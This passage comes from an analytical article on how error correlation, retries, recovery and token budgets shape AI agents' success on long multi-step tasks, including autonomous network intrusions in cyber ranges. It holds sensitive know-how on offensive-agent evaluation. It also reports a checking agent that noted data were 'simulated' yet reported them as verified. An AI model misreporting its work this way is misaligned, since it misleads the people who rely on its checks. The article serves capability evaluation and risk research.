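which is lower than the independent rate. This step is wrong. Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures per run. If some runs have more failures than before, others must have fewer, and in the examples above more of them have none at all.

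Both examples break the claimed limit. For the coin, ε is 0.5, T is 2 and ρ is 1, so the formula allows a success rate of at most 29%, but the true rate is 50%. For the mixture of good and bad runs it allows at most 25%, and the true rate is 52%. The sign is easiest to check with two steps:

P(neither fails) = 1 − 2ε + P(both fail)

Positive covariance makes it more likely that both fail, and that term is added, so it also makes it more likely that neither does.

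The discussion section of the same paper has a stronger version, in which the probability of failing a task grows at least as fast as ε × e^(ρT). With ε at 5% and ρ at 0.1, this expression passes 100% at 30 steps, which a probability cannot do. With a smaller constant in front, it would still pass 100%, but later. Khanal and colleagues infer that developers should prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. But spreading the same number of errors more evenly across runs would usually leave fewer error-free runs. Teaching agents to notice and repair their mistakes would help, but by lowering the error rate on later steps.

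Khanal and colleagues tested 10 open-weight models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a human up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. These averages suggest a slower decline than independent errors would produce, although the paper describes the decline as faster for most models. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the success rate on a task 24 times as long would be 0.15%. Even if the longest tasks took agents only three times as many steps as the shortest ones, a constant chance of failure per step would predict 44% success, still lower than the observed rate.

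The averages also combine very different kinds of work. As tasks got longer, a score that gives partial credit for completed subtasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software work, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. The paper concludes that human time is a poor guide to how complex a task is for an agent.

Long tasks can still have a lower success rate than the product of standalone rates predicts. This happens only when the conditional rates on some steps are lower than the standalone rates, as in the example of hidden mistakes. A hazard that rises during a run is evidence of this, and Zhao's analysis suggested such a rise for the strongest models in one of METR's data releases.

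Khanal and colleagues offer weak evidence that agents get worse as a run goes on. They used a detector to look for "meltdowns", in which an agent's pattern of tool use suddenly becomes disorganised. For DeepSeek V3, it flagged 4% of runs on the shortest tasks and 19% on the longest. The evidence is weak partly because a long run has more opportunities to trigger the detector, and partly because they have not yet checked the detector against a full set of hand-labelled runs. In addition, the two models with the most meltdowns on the longest tasks also had the best scores on them.

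### Predicted and observed success on 20 subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the product of per-step success rates with the results of complete runs, though not in cybersecurity. Its agents worked through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to each other. Each task begins with a failed request and an error message, and the agent has to fix the problem and deliver a specified result. The benchmark has 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks, set in 13 simulated systems called worlds. Each of 19 models attempted every task five times.

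Pooled across all models, the success rate was 92.9% on single subtasks and 74.4% on chains of 20. If each subtask in a chain failed independently, at the rate measured for that model on that subtask alone, the success rate on the chains would be 41.4%, which is 33 percentage points lower than observed. On chains of two, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%, although large differences between worlds cancelled out in that average.

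The 41.4% prediction already excludes some of the error from shared causes. Wan and colleagues calculated the product separately for each model and world, so differences between models and between worlds could not create the gap. Raising the pooled rate of 92.9% to the 20th power gives only 23%. The comparison is rough because the pooled rate includes worlds that they left out of the 41.4%, but it suggests that separating the data raised the prediction by about 18 points, a little over half the size of the remaining gap.

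They give two possible reasons for the remaining 33 points. One is that a model that handles the early subtasks in a world tends to handle the later ones too. The other is that the chain's grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on, so a run can pass without completing every subtask included in the product. They don't estimate how much of the gap each reason explains.

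Selective grading alone could explain the whole gap between the observed 74% and the prediction from multiplying all 20 subtask success rates. If only about seven subtasks had to succeed, and their rates were typical, independence would predict 74%. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls for 20 subtasks, so many of them probably skipped some. Correlated competence is also harder to defend as an explanation when the rates are specific to a model and world, because the same model would then have to do well in some runs and badly in others within the same world. The result shows that multiplying rates across the nominal number of steps can be badly wrong, but it isn't a clean measurement of correlation.

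The failures were also concentrated in two of the nine worlds that the 74.4% success rate covers. In those two, only 4.2% and 17.9% of runs on the 20-subtask chain succeeded, which implies a success rate of about 92% across the other seven. In nearly all the failed runs in those two worlds, the agent put the system into the correct final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Chains in most worlds were therefore about as easy as single subtasks, while in two worlds something specific to the task caused nearly every model to fail.

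Using only nine worlds also raises the observed rate. Wan and colleagues excluded two others in which no model ever completed the 20-subtask chain. In those worlds the grader checks steps that the instructions don't mention, although a reference solution does pass. Including them would lower the observed rate to 60.9%, still well above the predicted 41.4%, though the prediction would probably change too.

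Repeated attempts at the same task can also help reveal shared causes of failure. Each model tried each of 467 tasks five times. The share of tasks a model passed at least once ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share it passed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, had an average success rate of 68.5%. If that rate applied equally to every task, it would pass 99.7% of tasks at least once and 15% all five times. It actually passed 42.2% all five times, and no model passed more than 92.3% even once. Success depends heavily on the task, so a model that has failed a task is less likely to pass it on another attempt than its average rate suggests. Wan and colleagues consider the all-five rate more relevant to business software, where a wrong action can have lasting effects, but an attacker who can make many attempts may care more about succeeding once.

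The refusal problem also occurred in the experiment. A safety filter blocked 87.8% of one further model's runs, and the model passed 90.9% of the rest. Wan and colleagues left this model out of their rankings. Counting the blocked runs as failures would have lowered its pass rate per task to about 11%, and multiplying that rate over just two subtasks would have given about 1%.

### Wrong steps after wrong steps

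*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) looks for error propagation within individual trajectories. The dataset has 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, work in a computer terminal, and biological data analysis. Every step in the software engineering and terminal trajectories is labeled correct or incorrect. A step is incorrect if the agent's decision was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and leads away from any solution. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each trajectory and agreed fairly well on where it was (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

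In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If steps failed independently, the error rate would be the same whether the previous step was correct or wrong.

This clustering makes error-free runs more common than the average error rate suggests, but it also means that a run with one error is likely to contain several more. If the outcome of each step depended only on the outcome of the last one, the software figures would imply that agents get 4.8% of steps wrong in the long run. Software runs averaged 28 steps, and 28 independent steps at that error rate would all be correct 25% of the time. Because the error rate after a correct step is only 3.0%, the chance of an error-free run would instead be 43%.

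Differences in difficulty between runs, and not only error propagation, must account for some of the jump from 3.0% to 40.4%. If 12% of runs had a 40% error rate on every step and the rest had no errors, the data would show the same two figures even though no mistake caused another. Real runs are unlikely to divide that sharply, but smaller differences in difficulty would have a similar effect. Labelling may account for another part of the jump, because an agent that pursues one mistaken idea for ten steps can receive ten wrong labels for what is arguably a single mistake. Comparing error rates among runs of similar difficulty would help to separate these explanations, but Rahman and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

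There is more direct evidence that some errors cause others. Language models read each trajectory and classified every labelled mistake as new or the result of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Two language models agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.64), so the exact shares are uncertain, but the fall is what one would expect if earlier errors cause later ones.

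Whether an early error ruins a run depends on whether the agent gets useful feedback. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software engineering tasks but only 19% of terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the environment. A failing software test reveals an error even if the agent has overlooked it, and a passing test confirms the repair. In terminal work, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no similar way to check a fix. Rahman and colleagues describe these recovery findings as directional because the samples are smaller.

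The feedback an agent gets during an intrusion is more like that in terminal work than in software engineering. The agent may see immediately that a command has failed, but it has no ready-made tests to check whether its picture of the network is right. Hidden mistakes could therefore matter more in intrusions than in software engineering, though this is an inference from the type of feedback, since none of the trajectories came from an attack on a network.

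### The nearest test in cybersecurity

No published cyber study appears to have compared the product of standalone success rates for each step with the results of complete runs, as Wan and colleagues did. Jiang, Wang and colleagues come closest in *RangeFactory* (2026). They automatically built 1,148 small cyber ranges in which an agent must break into three machines in order, each reachable only through the one before. They gave each of four models one attempt at each range, limited to one hour and 300 turns, and recorded how many machines each run compromised. In the runs below, the evaluators told the agents which known flaw each machine had.

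The table's third column shows what an evaluator would predict by assuming that the success rate on the first machine applied to all three. The last column shows the average conditional rate on the second and third machines.

| Model | First machine | Prediction for all three | Observed for all three | Average rate on later machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 40% | 55.7% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 25% | 41.2% | 81% |
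| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 19% | 36.2% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 9% | 23.5% | 73% |

Every model did better on each later machine than on the first, although, as Jiang and colleagues emphasise, 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that compromised the first machine failed to complete the attack. Each model's end-to-end rate was 1.4 to 2.7 times the prediction. The improvement was largest for the weakest model. Shared causes would produce this pattern, because runs with a refusal, an unsuitable range or a poor start fail at the first machine, and a weaker model loses more runs that way.

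This isn't proof, because the later machines may be easier to break into, and their standalone rates may therefore differ from the rate on the first machine. GPT-5.6-Luna also tended to stop early, with a median of 86 tool calls compared with 138 to 152 for the others, and Jiang and colleagues counted refusals and early stopping as failures. But the time limit probably stopped some runs that would have reached the third machine with another hour, so the later rates may be too low.

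Tests done while building the ranges suggest that conditional rates can also be much lower than standalone rates. Before combining the vulnerable machines into networks, Jiang and colleagues had an agent attack each one alone, and they kept only the 239 it attacked successfully. In one sample of 200 three-machine networks built from these, 190 passed deployment checks. An agent that had the recorded procedure for every machine completed the whole attack on its first attempt in only 89 of those 190 networks (47%).

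The agent had a working method for each machine, so standalone results would suggest a success rate near 100%, which is somewhat too high because a method that worked once may not work every time. But some of the failures came from combining the machines. Jiang and colleagues attributed 77 of the 101 failures to how the agent carried out the attack and identified 24 conflicts between the machines and their new surroundings. For example, an attack that worked on an isolated machine might depend on a connection that the larger network blocks. A standalone test from a "correctly prepared" state can miss such a dependency, because the person preparing the state may not know which conditions will matter.

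Larger networks also reduced success when the attack stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues placed each chain of three machines in networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. From the smallest network to the largest, Kimi-K3's end-to-end rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and the other three models' rates fell by about the same number of points. Standalone rates measured in a small test network would probably be too high for an intrusion into a large one.

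The RangeFactory collection could support a proper test of independence. Its 1,148 ranges contain 287 different chains, each with three places for a vulnerable machine. 213 vulnerabilities fill those 861 places, so each appears about four times on average. An evaluator could have the same models attack each vulnerability alone, starting from the network position an agent would have during the full attack, and compare the success rate with the conditional rate in complete runs. Selective grading could not explain a gap between the two rates because, unlike in APIFlow-Bench, the agent has to complete every listed step in order.

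## How much do retries and recovery change the prediction?

The independence product assumes an agent gets one try at each step. If the agent can retry, multiplying one-try success rates can give a prediction that is too low by a factor of twenty or more.

An agent can retry a step using the same approach with small changes, or switch to another route, such as a different way onto the same machine. Both use the run's token budget. Restarting the whole run requires a new budget and, in a test, a reset network. A restart removes the agent's mistakes but also its progress.

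### Retrying a step

If an agent succeeds on each try with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of m tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^m

because the agent fails the step only if all m tries fail. With p at 90%, two tries give 99% and three give 99.9%. The table shows what this does to a 32-step intrusion if the steps are also independent of each other.

| Tries allowed at each step | End-to-end rate at 90% per try | End-to-end rate at 70% per try |
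|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 72% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 5 | above 99.9% | 93% |

Allowing one extra try per step raises the 90% agent's end-to-end success rate about twentyfold, to 72%, and adds little work because the agent seldom needs it. A run with up to two tries per step takes about 30 tries in total on average. If the agent instead restarted from the beginning after every failure, it would need up to 37 runs and about 200 tries on average to reach 72%.

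The formula holds only if the agent notices every failure. If the 90% agent gets a second try at each step but notices only half of its failures, its per-step rate is 94.5% and its end-to-end rate is 16%, compared with 72% if it noticed them all. The step must also still be possible after a failed try, and some mistakes make it impossible.

Evaluators can also count retries twice. A standalone test usually lets the agent work until it succeeds or runs out of budget, so a 90% success rate may already include several tries. Applying the formula to that 90% would predict a 72% chance of completing 32 steps, but the correct figure on the same assumptions is 3.4%. The formula requires the success rate per try, which evaluators seldom publish.

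### When the next try fails for the same reason

Attempts at the same step are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first to fail is often still present. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an early example from SWE-agent, a system that edits software. Edits by the model GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The first failure may have confused the model, or it may only have shown that the edit was hard.

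Retries help a long chain much less when some failures are permanent. Suppose an agent fails each step 10% of the time, and half of those failures happen because it lacks a skill or fact the step needs, so retrying can't help. Even unlimited retries then raise its success on each step only to 95%, which gives 19% over 32 steps. If every retry had an independent chance of success, the rate over the whole chain would approach 100%.

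Switching routes could raise that ceiling. If a second route worked in half of the cases where the first never would, the agent could reach 97.5% success per step and 44% overall. The benefit depends on whether the agent changes its approach and whether the second route needs the same thing the first one lacked.

Some evidence from outside cybersecurity suggests that agents don't change approach enough. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with large budgets on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. After each wrong answer, a prompt invited it to refine that answer or try a substantially different approach. A separate model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row.

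Repeated submissions raised the share of tasks solved, from the first submission to the last, by 10 percentage points on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 14 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs. Some runs failed even though the model learned after each submission that it was wrong. Of these, about 61% on TerminalBench and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro were stopped because the model repeated its answers, and the rest ran out of tokens. Some of the stopped models might have found a new idea if allowed to continue, so these figures may overstate how stuck they were.

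*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI (2026)* found similar behaviour in agents whose job was to improve another AI model. Extra tokens clearly improved results on easier tests, such as school mathematics problems. On the hardest test, a mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which is within the noise. The agents had used the extra compute to refine their initial strategy, but the task needed a different one.

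### Restarting the whole run

The same formula applies to restarts if p is the success rate of a whole run. An agent that completes 30% of its runs would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs.

However, the 30% may be an average over very different targets. Suppose the agent succeeds in 75% of runs on four targets in ten and never succeeds on the other six. The average is still 30%, but ten runs against a randomly chosen target succeed at least once only 40% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the next run on the same target succeeds falls from 30% to 11%, and after a second failure it falls to 3%.

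Correlation between steps makes a chain more likely to succeed, because an average of powers is never smaller than the power of the average. For the same reason, correlation between attempts makes retrying less effective. If each run against a target succeeds with probability s, the chance that all m runs fail is the average of (1 − s)^m over the targets, and variation in s between targets raises this chance.

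The benefit of retries depends on whether a shared cause belongs to the run or to the target. In the earlier example of good and bad runs, 90% of the good ones and 14% of the bad ones finished, or 52% overall. If each run is good or bad by chance, for instance because of the plan the agent happens to choose at the start, three runs succeed at least once 89% of the time. If instead half of all networks are easy and half are hard, three runs on the same network succeed at least once only 68% of the time. Results from single runs on many networks would look the same in both cases.

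The best measurements of repeated attempts come from tests on mathematics problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed data in which models from the Pythia family tried each of 128 problems many times. On any one problem, the chance of having no correct answer after k tries fell exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the problems, it fell far more slowly, as a power of k, because a few problems with very low success rates remained unsolved after most of the others had been solved.

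Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the number of problems with a single-try success rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for small p, the average failure rate after k tries falls in proportion to k^(−b). For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, b equals 1 and the average failure rate after k tries is exactly 1/(k + 1). The average success rate for one try is then 50%, but 9% of problems remain unsolved after ten tries, compared with 0.1% if every problem had a 50% success rate. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws (2024)* reached a similar power law by assuming that failure rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

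Restarts on different targets don't have this problem. A criminal group that moves to another company after each failure gets a new draw each time, so its successes accumulate at the average rate. An attacker who wants one particular network can succeed only if that network is among those the agent can break into. Risk models that multiply attempts per attacker by the chance of success per attempt, such as Murray and colleagues' model, fit the criminal group much better than the attacker with one target.

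An attempt on a real target can also benefit from earlier ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used progress a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. Evaluators prevent this when they reset the network between runs, but an attacker may still benefit from earlier progress if a company only partly cleans up an incident. Defenders can also make later attempts harder by adapting, as they did in the campaign Hutchins and colleagues described.

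### One long run or ten short ones

An agent with a fixed token budget can spend it all on one run or divide it among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared these choices by reanalysing their runs. The table shows the success rate, averaged over six models, for one run with the full budget and for ten runs with a tenth of the budget each, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded.

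| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Restarts helped most on the two question sets, where answers don't depend on the model's earlier actions. They helped least on the other three benchmarks, where the model works in an environment that keeps the results of its actions. There, ten short runs overtook one long run only near the largest budgets, because each short run has to repeat the early work before making new progress. An intrusion resembles these three benchmarks more than the question sets, and it probably has more early work to repeat.

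The TerminalBench result also shows that attempts at the same task depend strongly on each other. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A single 1-million-token run therefore probably solved between a third and a half of the TerminalBench tasks. If each run had an independent one-in-three chance of solving each task, ten runs would solve 98% of the tasks, compared with the 72% that McFadyen and colleagues observed.

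Newer models gained less from restarts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although that test had only 12 problems. The comparison included no cyber tasks, but if the trend holds for intrusions, the success rate of a single long run will become a better guide to what an agent can do with a given budget.

### Recovering from an error

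Retries deal with failures that the agent sees. For hidden mistakes, Wang and colleagues give a simple model in which a run is always in one of three states:

- clean, with no error;
- contaminated, with an error that the agent could still correct;
- failed, from which no run returns.

At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. Wang and colleagues chose q = 3% and b = 5% as an illustration and didn't measure them. The table applies those values over 32 steps and varies r.

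| Recovery rate per step | Not failed after 32 steps | Clean after 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 38% |
| 10% | 80% | 66% |
| 25% | 87% | 79% |
| 50% | 92% | 88% |

If an agent gets 97% of steps right, its errors are independent, and it can't recover from them, the share of clean 32-step runs is 0.97³², or 38%. Recovery raises that share to 88%, even though the agent makes mistakes just as often.

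The middle column is the more generous measure of success because it counts runs that are still contaminated at the end. An intrusion run that ends with a false picture of the network may have reached its objective anyway or may have wrongly recorded success, so the true end-to-end rate should lie between the two columns.

Small recovery rates matter so much because a contaminated run can recover before it fails. The chance that it fails first is b / (r + b). With b at 5%, that chance is 100% with no recovery, 33% with a 10% recovery rate, and 9% with a 50% recovery rate. Over a long run, the hazard settles near q × b / (r + b), so a 50% recovery rate lowers it from 3%, the rate at which errors occur, to about 0.27%. Wang and colleagues extended their illustration to 100 steps, where a 25% recovery rate raises survival from about 10% to about 60%.

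As in the earlier example of hidden mistakes, the hazard rises during a run even though every probability is constant. A run starts clean and cannot fail on its first step. With no recovery, about 42% of the surviving runs are contaminated after 32 steps, which gives a hazard of 2.1%.

There seems to be no direct estimate of r for intrusions, but Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a crude guess for other work. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks and 19% of terminal tasks. If these shares equal r / (r + b), the chance that recovery comes before failure, then at each step recovery is about 2.6 times as likely as failure in software, and failure is about four times as likely as recovery in terminal work. Later mistakes also caused some tasks to fail, so the real recovery rates are probably higher. With b at 5%, the recovery rate would be 13% per step in software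 and 1.2% in terminal work. Terminal work is the closer match for an intrusion, and its rate would put it near the top row of the table.

### Why agents miss their own errors

Wang and colleagues also examined how recovery fails, using 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on question answering, with some programming. A language model read each run in full and recorded where the first fatal error occurred, whether anything later contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

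In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One agent assigned to check results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported them as verified.

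An agent or a tool flagged an error in 29 runs, and agents responded to an error in 34, usually with a new plan or another try. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. This is a reason to expect retries to be correlated even when agents change their approach.

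Restoring an earlier state wouldn't always help either. The annotating model classified 35 runs as ones where returning the agents to the moment before the error would have been enough. It attributed the failure in 56 runs to the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and a restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. The errors also occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and a median of 67% of the run passed before they showed. Going back far enough to remove such an error discards most of the work.

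We can't tell from these runs how often agents recover, because Wang and colleagues selected only failures. That excluded any agent that corrected its mistake and finished the task, which partly explains why no run shows a complete repair. The annotations have no human check of agreement, although the annotated point where the error entered was within one step of a human-labelled "decisive mistake" in 59% of the runs that had such a label. Some of the failures had little to do with the agents' skill. In 45% of one group of 58 runs from the same collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, after which the harness usually printed an answer that no agent had written.

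The cyber evidence supports the same conclusion but includes fewer numbers. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of complete attack scenarios from the AI testing company Irregular, describes a common pattern in which a model does well on single tasks but fails when it has to put them in order or resolve errors it caused. Standalone tests start from a correct state, so they don't measure whether a model can resolve such errors.

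Trying to recover can also do damage. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a benchmark in which an agent acts on an outside system and the confirmation gets lost. Agents that simply tried again repeated the effect in 53% of trials. In an intrusion, repeating an action that has already changed the target can have a different effect the second time.

### What a larger token budget buys

Retries, new routes and recovery all use tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests on AISI's own collection of separate cyber tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The company Irregular ran parallel tests on its collection, with a limit of 1,000 turns. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget grew from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

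This rise is slower than independent retries would produce. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every 2 million tokens allowed another independent try with a 5% chance of success, at least one of the 25 tries that fit into 50 million would succeed 72% of the time. One would expect this gap if some tasks are far harder than others and many of the extra tokens go into repeating a failed approach.

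Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In the tests, this cost fell at first as the budget grew, because very short runs seldom succeed, and then rose. AISI attributes the rise to runs that continue after the model has made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it cannot solve. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10, so the cost of extra attempts would deter few attackers.

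A larger budget gives an agent room to finish long work as well as more tries. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time the task takes a skilled human, and found that the two rose roughly in proportion. None of the models in this work completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. The independence product doesn't account for running out of budget. If an evaluator allows 2.5 million tokens for each of 32 separate steps, the total is 80 million, and the product of those success rates would be a poor guide to a full run capped at 10 million.

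Retries and recovery can have a large effect on a single task. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one of six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. Without the cap, it solved that task on every attempt. Its failures under the cap came from running out of tokens, so continuing would have helped much more than restarting with the same budget.

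More tokens don't help every model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's seven-model comparison, found no point at which gains from extra compute stopped. But McFadyen and colleagues found that only three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, probably because it had met steps beyond its ability. Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing a high average number of steps but not all of them, and its unfinished runs probably needed something other than more tries of the same kind.

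Late in a very long run, starting again may be as good as continuing. *When Agents Slow Down (2026)* tested four agent systems on four benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and rated the quality of their solutions by Elo, where a 400-point lead means winning ten comparisons for every one lost. Keeping the best of ten times as many independent tries gains exactly 400 points, because the larger set is ten times as likely to contain the best try. The agents kept improving across the whole range, but in long runs their ratings rose no faster than they would have from independent tries. An agent can write another solution without losing anything, but an agent that restarts an intrusion loses its position in the network. Restarting should therefore become worthwhile later in an intrusion than on these benchmarks, if it does at all.

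The most recent range results suggest that some agents now recover well within a single run. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, solved a hardened simulated network in every completed run. The technical report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), describes them forming and testing hypotheses and repairing their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours. At least half of its successful runs would have counted as failures under the 50-million-token limit that AISI used for its separate tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt on the same network, so restarts did not help it.

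## Which mistakes end an intrusion attempt?

An agent cannot finish an intrusion, even with more tokens, if it crashes the one machine its next step depends on or if defenders remove it from the network. Such failures are probably much rarer than mistyped commands, but they limit how often even an agent with unlimited retries can complete a long intrusion.

### What an agent can lose

The table sorts terminal failures by what the agent loses. In each case, the same event may be only a setback.

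| What the agent loses | What happens | When the run can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A service | A program or machine that a later step needs crashes | It restarts, or another machine does the same job |
| An account | Failed logins lock an account the agent needs | The lock expires, or another account has the same rights |
| A foothold | The agent's connection to a machine it controlled drops | The same way in still works |
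| System state | The agent changes or destroys data or settings that a later step needs | Someone restores them |
| Access to the network | Defenders detect the agent and evict it | Nobody acts on the alert, or the eviction is incomplete |

Whether a loss ends the run depends on the network as well as the agent. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a six-machine network with two similar web servers. With no defender, it captured all six flags, which are markers planted on the machines as proof of access. When a defending agent secured one of the web servers, the attacker went in through the other and still captured four.

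A run that uses up its tokens, turns or time ends differently, because the network is still in a state from which a longer run could succeed. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, stopped each of six runs after two hours. On average, the agent still had 6.5 leads, such as a weakness it had noted but not followed up. In every run, it had also spent a long stretch returning to the same task.

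An agent can also get stuck on a step beyond its ability, even if it has lost nothing it needs and has plenty of budget left. An evaluator could tell these endings apart by saving a copy of the network whenever a run fails. If the same agent can finish from that copy with a larger budget, the run failed for lack of budget. If only a more capable agent can finish from it, the original agent lacked the ability. If the more capable agent succeeds on the original network but not on the saved copy, the failed run probably destroyed something it needed.

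Without a check like this, the cause of an unfinished run is open to dispute. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model's progress on The Last Ones was still rising at the 100-million-token cap, which suggests that some of its seven unfinished runs needed a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues judged that the same model's progress had levelled off, which points to a lack of ability or to terminal errors.

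### The ceiling on unlimited retries

Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability p and causes a terminal failure with probability t. Otherwise it does no harm and the agent can try again. To succeed on the third try, for example, the agent must first fail harmlessly twice. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first try, the second, and so on gives

P(step) = p + (1 − p − t)p + (1 − p − t)²p + … = p / (p + t)

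Over n such steps, the end-to-end success rate is at most (p / (p + t))ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nt/p) when t is much smaller than p. The table applies this formula to 32 steps with a 60% chance of success on each try, and also shows the effect of limiting the agent's tries per step.

| Tries allowed at each step | No terminal errors | t = 0.1% | t = 1% | t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 12% | 8% | 2% |
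| 5 | 72% | 68% | 44% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 95% | 59% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 95% | 59% | 8% |

With one try per step, this agent would finish about one run in 13 million. Ten tries per step bring it close to its maximum success rate. Terminal errors therefore matter a great deal to an agent with many retries, but little to one with few, because ordinary failures stop that agent first.

At t = 1%, only one failed try in forty is terminal, but eliminating most of the terminal errors would raise the ceiling more than eliminating most of the harmless ones. Raising the success rate per try from 60% to 90% cuts harmless failures from 39% of tries to 9% and lifts the ceiling only from 59% to 70%. Cutting terminal errors from 1% to 0.1% instead lifts it to 95%. An evaluator who counts all errors together would miss this difference.

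The formula assumes that p and t stay the same on every try. If terminal errors are concentrated on some networks, the average success rate is higher than the formula gives. For example, if t is zero on half of all networks and 2% on the other half, the ceiling is 68%, compared with 59% when t is 1% everywhere. If repeated tries make defenders more suspicious, t rises with each try and the ceiling is lower. An agent that keeps trying a step it can never complete will eventually make a terminal error, as long as t is above zero.

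Tests of individual steps can miss errors that end an intrusion attempt. Happe and Cito point out that an attack on a known flaw may crash the target, which ends the current attempt and removes routes that later steps could have used. An evaluator who restores the network after each step would record one failed try and not see the effect on later steps.

Small values of t are also hard to measure. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tries needs about 53 tries to complete 32 steps, so ten full runs contain roughly 530 tries. If t is 1%, the evaluator should see about five terminal errors. If t is 0.1%, there is a 59% chance of seeing none. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 tries without a terminal error.

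### What testers have recorded

Happe and Cito's two studies both use Game of Active Directory, a practice network with three domains, which are groups of machines and accounts under common administration. Many companies use Active Directory, a Microsoft system, to manage accounts and permissions. Happe and Cito chose this network for the 2025 study partly because simpler testbeds often leave out the consequences of mistakes. For instance, if a testbed disables account lockouts to make the simulation easier to run, a wrong password guess has no consequences.

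In that study, 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid, with a range of 27.5% to 45.7% across runs. The agent still took over at least one user account in every run, because it usually read the error message and corrected the command or tried another tool. That is far short of controlling the network, but it shows that an agent can make many recoverable errors and still complete part of an intrusion.

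The agent was instructed to prevent account lockouts. When it detected one, it commonly noted in its plan to retry that account later, so a lockout caused a delay but did not end the run. The results tables count invalid commands, compromised accounts and remaining leads, but not lockouts or crashes.

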